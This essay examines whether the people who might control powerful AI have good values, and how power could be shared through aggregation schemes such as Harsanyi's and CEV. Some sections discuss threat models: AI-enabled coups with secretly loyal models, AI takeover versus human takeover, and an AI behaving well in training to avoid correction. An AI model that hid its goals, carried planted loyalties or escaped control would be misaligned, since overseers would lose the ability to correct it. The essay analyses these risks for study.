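Comparing leaders with other people can't show whether power changed the leaders or whether they already differed, so researchers have assigned power at random in the laboratory. Samuel Bendahan and his colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Participants acting as leaders decided how much money they and their followers would receive, and could choose options that earned themselves more but reduced the group's total. The researchers gave some leaders more followers or a wider range of options than others.

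In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders took more at the group's expense when they had more followers or more options. In the second, which had 240 participants and lasted longer, people who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

Leaders can behave worse without caring any less about their followers. Suppose a leader gives each follower an altruism weight of 0.2 and can gain $10 by costing one follower $15. The follower's loss counts as only $3 to the leader, so the leader takes the money. Without that option, the same person would have looked decent. The experiments show that power leads to worse behaviour, but much of the effect may come from opportunity. The decline among honest leaders is better evidence that people change,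 though they may just have learned how profitable the selfish options were.

No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments, and some related findings have not held up. Adam Galinsky and his colleagues reported in 2006 that people made to feel powerful became worse at taking another person's perspective. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project in which some 20 universities repeated well-known experiments, found no clear sign of this effect. Another famous study reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" raised testosterone and made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and her colleagues repeated it in 2015 with 200 people and found neither effect. These failures don't refute Bendahan's results, because giving people real control over others' money is different from asking them to remember having power or hold a pose. But there is less evidence that power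 changes how people think than the popularity of the claim suggests.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that power may have made some powerful people nasty, but their own data offer little support for this. When they measured personality again at the end of the 14 years, disagreeableness still had no relationship with power. If rising through an organisation had made people much more disagreeable, the powerful should have scored higher by then.

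Neither kind of study examined anything close to absolute rule. The laboratory leaders controlled small sums, and bosses, employment contracts and courts limited what the managers could do. We don't know how much a decade of unaccountable power would change an ordinary person.

### The people who build and direct AI

Much less is known about people in the AI industry than about politicians and managers. The largest relevant survey of technology founders dates from 2017, before the current generation of AI companies became important. For that survey, published in 2019, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra questioned more than 600 American technology entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs tended to support redistribution, liberal social policies and policies that benefit people in other countries, but they opposed government regulation of business. Few other wealthy Americans combined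 these views.

The surveyed technology entrepreneurs supported policies that help foreigners, which suggests that they were relatively universalist, at least in their politics. But technology companies also gain from open trade and immigration, so some of this support may have been self-interested. A founder can also favour higher taxes and foreign aid and still treat individual people callously. The survey is best treated as a record of past views, since most of these entrepreneurs had nothing to do with advanced AI and their views may have changed.

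Surveys of AI researchers have mostly been about AI itself. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and her colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, though they objected less to other military uses. They trusted international and scientific organisations more than national militaries, and a strong majority wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. In 2025 researchers at University College London published a larger survey, which also dealt mainly with the benefits and risks of AI and who should be responsible for it.

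These answers give some reason to think that few AI researchers are eager to help kill people. They don't show how much researchers care about strangers, because someone may refuse to build weapons out of concern for the victims, distrust of generals or fear for their own reputation. No published study seems to have given a large sample of AI researchers the division task from the World Poll or the D16, although both take only a few minutes.

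Nobody appears to have measured the altruism weights, dark traits or attitudes to outsiders of the people who run the leading AI laboratories. Results for other groups are a poor substitute, because laboratory heads are not elected, as German politicians are, and those who founded their companies did not need a manager's approval to rise. Some may have entered the field to make money and others to prevent a disaster, and these motives could affect k in opposite directions.

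Even a reliable k would be very weak evidence about any particular person. In the example with a k of 3, each leader would still have a 91.5 percent chance of *not* having the trait. A questionnaire wouldn't settle whether someone has it, because anyone who expected to lose control of a company over a bad score would have a strong reason to give kind answers. Records of how people treated subordinates and rivals when they had little to fear would be harder to fake.

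## What follows if a few people direct powerful AI

The values of the people who run AI companies matter more if nobody can stop them from acting on those values. Even absolute rulers have needed other people's cooperation. A king who ordered a massacre needed soldiers to carry it out, officials to find the victims and farmers to feed the soldiers, and any of these people could refuse, desert or do the job badly.

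Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could openly staff it with AI systems that obey only them. Someone involved in training a system could give it a secret loyalty that it would keep after an army or ministry adopted it. Or a small group could keep the best system for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else.

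Success at intent alignment, one part of AI safety, would make it easier for a ruler to have their wishes carried out. Intent-aligned AI tries to do what the person or group directing it wants. Human subordinates are also influenced by their own scruples, fears and laziness, whereas a workforce of intent-aligned AI would act only on the ruler's wishes.

### How much refusal has restrained rulers

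Soldiers who refused orders have sometimes helped stop a seizure of power. A coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors found other commanders. In Rwanda, most Hutu men took no part in the genocide, but the organisers needed only a minority to carry it out.

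Refusal therefore works best when rulers need nearly everybody, or need a few people with rare skills. AI companies' staff are in a strong position for now. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They could have used the same power against him. A company whose AI did most of the research could ignore such a threat.

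The argument that AI could enable coups has limits. AI can replace clerks and analysts sooner than infantry, so plotters would need human troops until robots could replace them. Rival companies and governments with AI systems almost as good could defend themselves.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that they would be giving it the means to seize a country while having few people to monitor it. A misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could then easily take power for itself. If this is right, attempting a coup also raises the risk of an AI takeover.

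### Who can direct the strongest systems

In late 2026 a few companies direct the strongest American AI systems. Their boards can dismiss some of the people in charge, but not all. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who supervise him.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four commitments: controls on how models behave, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and leaves each company to find its own auditor and testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).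 By December the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

These controls are meant to keep models from doing things their developers did not intend, such as hacking into other organisations' systems. A model that helped its owner seize power when asked would be working as intended. An independent auditor or board committee might still notice the problem, but none of the reported commitments restricts what an owner may ask a model to do.

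Governments can restrain companies, but they could also control powerful AI themselves. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Some observers expect the US government to take over the leading companies' systems before those systems become powerful enough to threaten it. The values of the president and a few officials would then be the ones that mattered.

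Developers also publish rules on whom their models should obey. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then users'. OpenAI rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to undermine human autonomy.

Anthropic goes further in its January 2026 constitution for its model, Claude. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic, too, worries that AI could make human helpers unnecessary.

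If training could make AI models reliably follow a rule against helping with coups, they might be a better check than human soldiers, because every copy would refuse at once. But the people best placed to seize power at an AI company may also be able to train a version without the rule. Anthropic's constitution already does not cover some models the company trains for specialised uses. A model may also fail to recognise a coup when its task is only to schedule lorries or summarise police reports.

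An owner's opinions can influence a model even if nobody intends them to. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison and several news organisations reported that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Willison found no instruction to do so in the model's prompt. xAI said the model had reasoned that, because xAI had built it, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company changed the model's instructions to prevent this. Users noticed the behaviour because they could see the searches, but they would have no such evidence if a model had absorbed its owner's views during training.

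### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a world that AI has taken over with one that a person or small group has taken over using AI. Davidson leans toward thinking the human takeover would be worse, whereas many people who worry about AI seizing power assume that human control would be better. He calls his argument a rough research note.

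Davidson first compares average humans with average AI systems. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and people still benefit from selfishness. Developers reward models for being kind and honest, and can monitor their behaviour much more closely than anyone can monitor a person's. Davidson thinks current models are already nicer than people and future ones probably will be too. He is less sure about systems trained mostly on automatically scored tasks such as software engineering, because this training rewards success whether or not the model is kind.

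An average person would not seize the world, however, and perhaps an average AI wouldn't either. Davidson therefore asks what a takeover would imply about the values of whoever carried it out. He first supposes that only someone with bad enough values would attempt one. In that case, an AI that took over might have worse values than a human who did, even if AI is better on average, because AI's values are much harder to predict.

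Suppose we score values on a scale where humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those below −2 seize power, the humans who seize it average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

Davidson then argues that willingness to seize power depends less on someone's long-term goals than on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom. Developers try to give AI good values and to make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that the corrigibility training had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values.

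This can reverse the result. Suppose respect for rules follows a bell curve, and only the least respectful 2.3 percent of humans and of AI systems would seize power. If respect for rules correlates with good values at 0.8 among humans but only 0.3 among AI systems, the humans who seize power score −1.9 on good values on average, and the AI systems score −1.1. If the correlation among AI systems is above about 0.41, the AI systems that seize power are once more worse than the humans. Nobody knows what these correlations are, so the comparison could go either way.

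Davidson expects a human who seized control of the world to have strong dark traits. If 3 percent of people have such traits and are 100 times as likely as others to attempt a takeover and succeed, they would carry out 76 percent of takeovers. He also thinks humans are more likely than AI to do terrible things out of sadism or revenge, because developers will try not to encourage these motives in AI, and these motives would not help an AI with alien goals achieve them.

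People with dark traits often mistreat others to get something. A ruler who was safe and had everything he wanted would have less reason to do so, and might behave better than he did while gaining power. This is plausible if greed or fear drove him, but safety and wealth would not stop a ruler who hurts people for pleasure or revenge.

Davidson's last consideration is competence, which he thinks matters a great deal. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely intelligent, so it should avoid disastrous mistakes, for instance in responding to threats. But he concedes that a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too, so this counts only against rulers who ignore that advice.

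### The case for preferring a human ruler

The main reply to Davidson is that humans are more likely than a misaligned AI to value something good. Nearly everyone likes friendship, love, games and pleasure, and even a selfish ruler would probably want some of these in the world. A misaligned AI might fill the world with things no human would value.

Davidson expects an AI's goals to be recognisable to humans, because people and AI systems learn many of the same concepts. Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected on the forum LessWrong that AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not intend. For example, one system trained to identify tumours had learned to identify rulers in the images instead. Another reader replied that humans can still understand an unintended goal, such as finding rulers. One critic accepted this but expected the goals of more complex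 systems to be harder to recognise, while admitting that this was only an intuition.

A deeper objection is that good behaviour during training may not be evidence of an AI's goals. An AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because misbehaving would get it corrected. The reader who made this point thinks such an AI's goals would be close to random, and that most random goals leave no place for people. This reader therefore disagrees with Davidson mainly about how hard alignment is. An AI that takes over may well be kind if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, the AI's earlier kindness doesn't show that it will be kind after taking over.

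Critics also argue that AI is more likely than people to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that. One reader answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. The reader argued that Hitler, who needed other people's cooperation, might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with AI he preferred.

The critic thought that most human desires, apart from physical needs, concern how other people feel and behave. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to fear him needs other people to exist. The other reader doubted that this would protect anybody, since AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans. But survival is valuable even under a terrible ruler, because conditions might improve later, whereas extinction is permanent.

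Another reader's argument that a dictator's cruelty would mostly be local seems too hopeful. The reader reasoned that few power-hungry people care what happens in distant galaxies, so life there might be good even if life near the dictator was awful. But many people have strong views on how everyone ought to live, and a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might take the distant resources for himself.

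The evidence on human values partly supports the critics, since most people seem to care at least a little about strangers' welfare. But we can't infer much from typical people about the sort of person who would take over the world. Humans are probably more likely than misaligned AI to create a good future, but perhaps also more likely to create one full of deliberate suffering. Someone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome should therefore fear AI more, while someone who thinks mass torture would be worse has a stronger reason to fear humans.

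How people gain control also affects what they are likely to do with it. One reader noted that if AI companies fail to protect their models from theft, power may go to whoever was willing and able to steal one. Such people would probably have worse values than those who gained control lawfully. Better security would make this less likely and also make it harder for a misaligned AI to escape.

### What indifferent, partial and hostile rulers would do

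AI might make the world so rich that helping everyone would cost a ruler almost nothing. Suppose a ruler gives his own consumption a weight of 1 and the consumption of all outsiders together a weight of A. By the logarithmic formula for altruism weights, he would give outsiders a share of A/(1 + A). The table shows the results if the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size:

| Weight on all outsiders together | Outsiders' share | Size of share, compared with today's world economy |
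|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 333 times as large |
| 0.1 | 9% | 91 times as large |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10 times as large |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | The same |
| 0 | 0% | Nothing |

In a very rich world, a ruler who cared very little about outsiders would still leave them with as much as the whole world has now, but a completely indifferent ruler would leave them nothing. The difference between a little concern and none could therefore matter more than the difference between a little and a lot.

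Logarithmic utility may not describe a ruler who wants to build as many monuments as possible and values the millionth as much as the first. Such a ruler might give outsiders nothing despite caring about them a little.

**An indifferent ruler** would not choose to help outsiders, even if he had to give up almost nothing to do it. But he would not object to helping them either, so a daughter or adviser who cared about them might persuade him. In the past, indifferent rulers fed their subjects because they needed taxes, soldiers and labour. If AI did all the work, outsiders would have nothing to bargain with. The ruler would not want to kill them, but he might let them starve or drive them off land he wanted for power stations. He might also disarm or kill them if he thought they could rebel.

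Oil states are a rough comparison, because their rulers depend less on their subjects' work and taxes. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family has grown very rich from oil while most people have remained poor. This shows how little a government may share when it doesn't need its people, though it doesn't prove that the family is indifferent to them.

A ruler who favours a group would look after its members whether or not he needed their work. Kuwait's government, which is funded mainly by oil, gives its citizens free health care, subsidies and secure jobs, but offers far less to the foreign workers who make up most of the population. Outsiders could still do well under a ruler with ordinary favouritism, because even a smaller share of a vast fortune would make them very comfortable.

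The danger increases if a ruler's group is in conflict with another. Many Americans in the nuclear-strike experiment would have killed 100 foreign civilians to save one soldier. The group a ruler favours may also be smaller than his subjects expect. People usually favour family and friends more than compatriots, so a president who promised to put the nation first might share the benefits of AI mainly with his relatives and allies.

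**A hostile ruler** would also be able to harm people at lower cost. Someone with an altruism weight of −0.05 will pay up to five cents to make another person a dollar worse off, so he will refuse if it costs 25 cents but agree if AI reduces the cost to one cent. Falling costs can therefore lead a ruler with only a mild dislike of a group to persecute it. Slave owners who hated the people they enslaved lost money by killing them, but a ruler with no need for labour would not have that deterrent.

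Being safe would do little to soften a ruler who believed that some people deserve to suffer. If he agreed with the roughly one in ten British and American respondents who endorsed eternal punishment, he might consider it his duty to build a real hell. With powerful AI, he would not need to find guards willing to run it.

### American or Chinese control

Many American officials describe AI as a race with China. IANS reports that when Trump signed the accord, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and added that there would probably be no second place.

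People who hope the United States will win point out that elections, courts and a free press limit its leaders, while the Chinese Communist Party censors its critics and persecutes minorities such as the Uyghurs. The Party could use AI to watch everyone at little cost. They also argue that open debate has helped liberal countries extend concern to women, minorities and animals, and could lead to further moral progress. Entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control, so there is little evidence for some observers' hope that a Chinese government nobody could overthrow would have less need to control what people say.

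Sceptics reply that AI could free an American president or company head from the limits that make American control attractive. They also think the Chinese Communist Party's determination to keep power might make it more cautious about building AI it cannot control. That would help only if its officials reported problems honestly, and officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors.

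People also disagree about how wealth would be shared. A nominally communist government might share the benefits of AI more evenly than a few American billionaires would, or it might neglect its citizens once it no longer needed their work. Someone can also prefer American control and still oppose racing for it, if the race makes war or a misaligned AI more likely.

Surveys of the two populations can't settle the question. In the World Poll, universalism varied far more within countries than between them. If answers follow bell curves, then about 42 percent of the time, a random person from a country one standard deviation more universalist than the average country would be less universalist than a random person from an average one.

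Rulers are also not a random sample of their citizens. The Chinese Communist Party's top committee has seven members, chosen from about 100 million party members, and only slightly more Americans direct the strongest AI systems. In both countries, how people reach these positions may matter more than the values of the population they come from. Even if Chinese respondents really are more likely than Americans to endorse eternal punishment, we can't conclude that Chinese leaders are more likely than American leaders to endorse it.

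Institutions are probably a better guide than national averages. Taiwan shares much of mainland China's culture, but its voters can remove their leaders and its newspapers can criticise them. American control would be safer for outsiders to the extent that similar limits on leaders survived the arrival of powerful AI. Even then, foreigners would still depend on the goodwill of a government they couldn't vote out.

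## What follows if AI serves the values of many people

A hostile person who shares control of AI with eight billion others can do far less harm than one who rules alone. How much less depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. It might add up everyone's preferences, work out what people would want if they thought harder, or give each person a share of the world's resources and leave them to bargain.

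### Leaving malice out of the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for adding up preferences. He asked what society someone would choose if they had an equal chance of becoming anyone in it, with that person's tastes and circumstances. According to the standard theory of choice under risk, they would choose the society with the highest average utility. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* traces the argument to Harsanyi's first publication, in 1953.

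The sum has an ugly consequence when some preferences are hostile. Suppose each person's utility is their own welfare plus everyone else's welfare, multiplied by the altruism weight they give each of those people. In the total, one person's welfare then counts

1 + (the sum of the weights that everyone else gives that person).

If a man gives his own welfare a weight of 1, 20 neighbours each give it −0.05, and nobody else cares about him, the weights add up to zero and his welfare counts for nothing. With 1,000 such neighbours, the weights add up to −49, so the weighted total of everyone's welfare rises when he suffers, even though each neighbour dislikes him only mildly.

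Harsanyi therefore proposed leaving out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought our duty to satisfy other people's preferences comes from a general goodwill toward them, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. A hostile man would still belong to the moral community, and his other preferences, such as those for food, safety and friendship, would count as much as anyone's.

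Harsanyi had to add this exclusion as a separate principle because it doesn't follow from the thought experiment. Someone might accept a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the man in return for a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being a neighbour who enjoys his pain.

It is unclear who should decide which preferences are antisocial. A mother who wants her daughter's murderer to suffer in prison may feel malice or may want justice, and envy of the rich can look like an objection to inequality. People would also learn to disguise their motives, for instance by asking for quiet streets when they want a minority to leave. An AI that added up preferences would have to judge these motives, and whoever trained it would choose the standard.

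In addition to excluding malice, Harsanyi wanted to set aside decisions that seem to result from rashness or strong excitement, according to Heath (1988) in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*. Heath asks in the subtitle whether a theory that puts personal freedom at risk can really be just.

Another objection is that leaving out some people's wishes isn't neutral between people. But counting hostile wishes isn't neutral either, since it makes a hated man's welfare count for less than his neighbour's. This reply also applies to kind wishes, though, because counting them makes some people's welfare count for more. If a million fans each gave a singer's welfare a weight of 0.001, it would count 1,001 times as much as a hermit's. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any "external preferences", meaning wishes about what other people should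 have, whether kind or cruel. Leaving them all out treats everyone alike, but a father's wish for his daughter to recover would then count only through its effect on his own life.

Adding up happiness instead of preferences would not solve the problem. Ng (1999) follows Harsanyi's reasoning to the conclusion that we should add up happiness, while allowing that satisfying preferences may usually be the best policy in practice. A total of happiness leaves out a hostile wish that brings nobody pleasure, but it still includes a sadist's pleasure in watching his victim suffer.

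### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, proposed a way to deal with hatred without anyone listing bad preferences. A superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where these improved wishes agreed and leave options open where they did not.

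In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew the facts.

Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his only real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded as he wishes, the thought of the murder would horrify him. The AI should therefore conclude that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

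Three quantities limit how far the AI should trust such a conclusion. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today, *muddle* is how much his wishes contradict one another, and *spread* is how unpredictable his future wishes are. When the AI combines different people's wishes, strong and consistent ones count for more, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

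The proposal could weaken the influence of hatred. Some people would give up a hatred because they learned it rested on a false belief, and others, like Fred, would give it up because they never wanted to feel it. The hatreds that remained would often conflict, since people hate different groups. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to stop the AI from acting than to make it act, which would give the intended victims an advantage over their enemies.

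That last protection is less secure than it looks. While revising the essay, Yudkowsky worried that requiring broad agreement from the start could make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes. He came to think the rules about agreement suited a world people might later choose to live in, and said they might not belong in the AI's initial design.

Unlike Harsanyi, Yudkowsky also refused to remove hatred by hand. A programmer who keeps compassion and deletes hatred has made a moral judgement, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate everyone's capacity for such judgements rather than obey one programmer's judgement. He thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

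Yudkowsky admitted that this restraint could lead to a terrible result. Suppose that only 20 percent of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80 percent would not vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent minds. The rule would not harm any of the existing people who vote. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but he called his own evidence for this worthless.

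Yudkowsky's remedy was an off switch. A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it. The judge could not ask for changes, because Yudkowsky thought that would amount to taking over the world, whereas a rejection would leave humanity no worse off than before. But the judge would have to distinguish a bad future from one that is merely shocking, as the present would be to most people from 1800.

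### Whether hatred would survive reflection

Fred is an easy case because he disapproves of his own hatred. In a 2021 post called *Morality is scary*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that many people who work on AI alignment have too flattering a view of human morality, in which people suspect their moral views are confused and want to reason their way to better ones. Dai thinks most people use morality to compete for status, which can push a society toward extremes, as in Mao's China.

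If Dai is right, more time and intelligence might only make people better at the competition. In a later comment, Dai adds that people seldom discuss such a motive because admitting to it lowers their status. A good outcome may require a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values that is convincing enough for everybody to accept.

Fanatics are the hardest case. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that they may still endorse their values after idealisation, because they regard doubt as evil. Fred wishes he hated less, but a fanatic may wish he were more devoted and felt less pity, so making him "more the person he wished he were" would make him worse. Yudkowsky's proposal also lets people decide which parts of themselves the AI should extrapolate, so a fanatic could ask it to leave out his doubts.

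Knowledge would still change many fanatics' minds. Someone who trusts a holy book or a party because they believe it is never wrong might lose that trust after seeing its mistakes. But someone who simply thinks the wicked deserve to suffer may have made no factual error that the AI could correct.

Requiring people's wishes to agree would help less against these beliefs than against ordinary hatreds. Fanatics of different faiths disagree about who is evil, so they would block one another's plans. But they could all support a general rule that evil people should suffer forever. Yudkowsky's method also gives more weight to strong and consistent preferences, which fanatics have. The roughly one in ten British and American survey respondents who endorsed eternal punishment might therefore outweigh a much larger group who found the idea distasteful but had never thought about it. They probably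 would not if most other people, on reflection, felt strongly that nobody should suffer forever.

People without fanatical views may not converge either. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. They argue that people today agree on goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of both.

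Many people may also refuse to act on the conclusions their ethical reflection would reach. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of someone choosing a birthday present for their partner. They may suspect that, after years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger, but they will buy it anyway. Politicians likewise choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. People could use superintelligent advisers in the same way.

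### When everyone is rich

A more optimistic argument doesn't assume that people's values will improve. Selfish wants are cheap to satisfy because one person can consume only so much, whereas someone who wants to help others can always find another person to help. If AI makes everyone enormously rich, even people with only a little altruism might spend most of their wealth on it.

A simple model shows the effect. Measure income in multiples of what a person earns today. Let c be what they spend on themselves and g what they spend on others, and suppose that they want to make

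ln(c) + 0.01·g

as large as possible. The next unit spent on themselves adds 1/c, and the next unit spent on others always adds 0.01. They will therefore keep everything until c reaches 100 and give away the rest. At today's income they look completely selfish, but at 1,000 times that income they give away 90 percent, and at a million times, 99.99 percent. In the example of the rich ruler, who shared a constant fraction of his wealth however much it grew, concern for others also followed a logarithm. The optimistic argument depends on its fading more slowly than self-interest does.

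Christiano (2013) argues in *Why might the future be good?* that how good a world is depends mostly on how much people deliberately try to make it good, even if they don't try very hard. Christiano also describes another route to a good future, in which self-interested people bargain with one another and create a world that is pleasant to live in.

Kind groups could expand as quickly as ruthless ones by leaving most of their spending on welfare until later. People who care about future generations may even save more and so end up with a larger share of the world's wealth. But patient fanatics could do the same. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, argues that people with good values might fail to make the future go well even if they had disproportionate influence. It concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to the future going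 well.

How little the very rich give away is a further reason for doubt. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 percent, that would earn $800 billion a year, but billionaires give away only about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that income. Some selfish wants also keep growing with wealth. A person might want twice as many galaxies, just as a collector might want twice as many stamps, or want to own more galaxies than a rival.

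Hatred may be as hard to satisfy as altruism. If the last term in the model stood for punishing sinners instead of helping people, the same person would spend 90 percent of their income on punishment once that income had grown a thousandfold. As people get richer, the desires that are hardest to satisfy therefore gain influence, whether they are kind or cruel.

Suppose everyone has an equal share of the world's resources, and that 90 percent of people spend 1 percent of their share on helping others, 2 percent spend 20 percent of theirs on harming others, and the remaining 8 percent do neither. People would then spend 0.9 percent of all resources on helping (0.90 × 0.01) and 0.4 percent on harming (0.02 × 0.20). The harm would outweigh the help if each unit spent on harming did more than 2.25 times (0.9/0.4) as much bad as a unit spent on helping did good.

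That ratio is not hard to reach. Few people would accept a day of torture in exchange for three days of pleasure, and it may take fewer resources to make someone miserable than happy. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 90 percent spent 5 percent of their resources on helping, harm would have to be more than 11.25 times as bad.

The calculation also leaves out the other 98.7 percent of resources, which people spend on themselves or save. If that spending did a tenth as much good per unit as deliberate help, harm would have to be about 27 times as bad to outweigh all the good. Such self-interested spending is Christiano's other route to a good future, but it can also hurt others unintentionally. As *Convergence and Compromise* notes, people slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, though hardly anyone who buys the meat wants the animals to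 suffer. Better technology could remove the need for such farms, but only if people cared enough to switch or the alternative was cheaper.

### Trades and threats

People who want different things can often do better by trading with one another than by using their resources separately. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves both sides thinking the world is better or their moral duties are better fulfilled. For instance, someone who hates littering might agree to recycle if a keen recycler stops dropping litter. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, argues that even opponents and defenders of abortion could find such deals, allowing both to gain from a dispute that one side would otherwise have to lose.

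Groups with different values could gain enormously from deals with each other in a civilisation that had spread through space. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a large group with common-sense values and a smaller one that wants as much total happiness as possible. If the first took the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies within reach, both would get almost everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources, so people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society whose members have both. AI could help by finding suitable deals and enforcing contracts between groups that don't trust each other.

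Trade works badly between people who want all the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, even though they may seem more like each other than like an environmentalist.

A group with mild hatred might be easy to buy off. Someone with an altruism weight of −0.05 would agree not to harm a stranger by a dollar in return for slightly more than five cents, and the stranger would gladly pay that. Fanatics are less likely to accept, because they see compromise with evil as a betrayal of something sacred. If victims are willing to pay, people also have a reason to become hostile or pretend to be.

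A threat goes further, because the person making it proposes to do harm *in order to* get something. If Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed.

A standard model of bargaining, devised by the mathematician John Nash, shows how threats can pay. Suppose two groups divide 100 units of resources and value every unit equally. If they fail to agree, the hostile group gets H and the other group gets K. Nash's solution gives each side what it would have had anyway plus half of the gain from agreeing, so the hostile group receives

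(100 + H − K)/2.

If H is 5 and K is 85, the hostile group gets 10 units. Now suppose it can credibly threaten to destroy 40 of the other group's units if talks fail, and doing so would not reduce its own. K then falls to 45, and the hostile group triples its share to 30 units without destroying anything.

Hostile people's threats are also more believable. If carrying out a threat would use up a purely selfish person's resources, they would rather not do it once the victim has refused their demand, and the victim knows this. Someone who enjoys the victim's suffering may go ahead anyway. The people who care most about others are the easiest to threaten, because an enemy can hurt them by hurting anyone. They may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

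Some threats would probably fail, and whoever made them would then have to carry them out or lose credibility. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that carrying out threats could make the future worse than nothing. The danger is greatest if great suffering is much worse than great happiness is good, since even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could then cancel most of the value of the rest. A law against threats would help, but those who profit from threats would have to give up an advantage, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would agree to such a law or that it would last.

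### What a hostile 5 percent could do

Suppose that 5 percent of the world's people want to harm a particular minority, and everyone has an equal say. The damage they could do depends on the rule for combining people's wishes:

| Rule | What the hostile 5 percent could do | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up all preferences | Reduce how much the minority's welfare counts | Slight goodwill from everyone else |
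| Majority rule | Decide close votes and trade their support for harmful laws | A majority that objects to the harm |
| A veto for every group | Block help for the minority, or demand payment for allowing it | Limits on what groups may veto |
| Dividing the resources | Harm anyone within their own territory | A ban that outsiders can enforce |

When an AI adds up preferences, slight goodwill from most people can offset the hostility of a few. If the hostile 5 percent each give members of the minority a weight of −0.05, the other 95 percent can cancel this with an average weight of only about 0.0026 (0.05 × 5/95). If everyone else were indifferent, however, the minority's welfare would have a huge negative weight in the total. Harsanyi's exclusion of hostile preferences would protect the minority even then, provided that the AI recognised the hostility.

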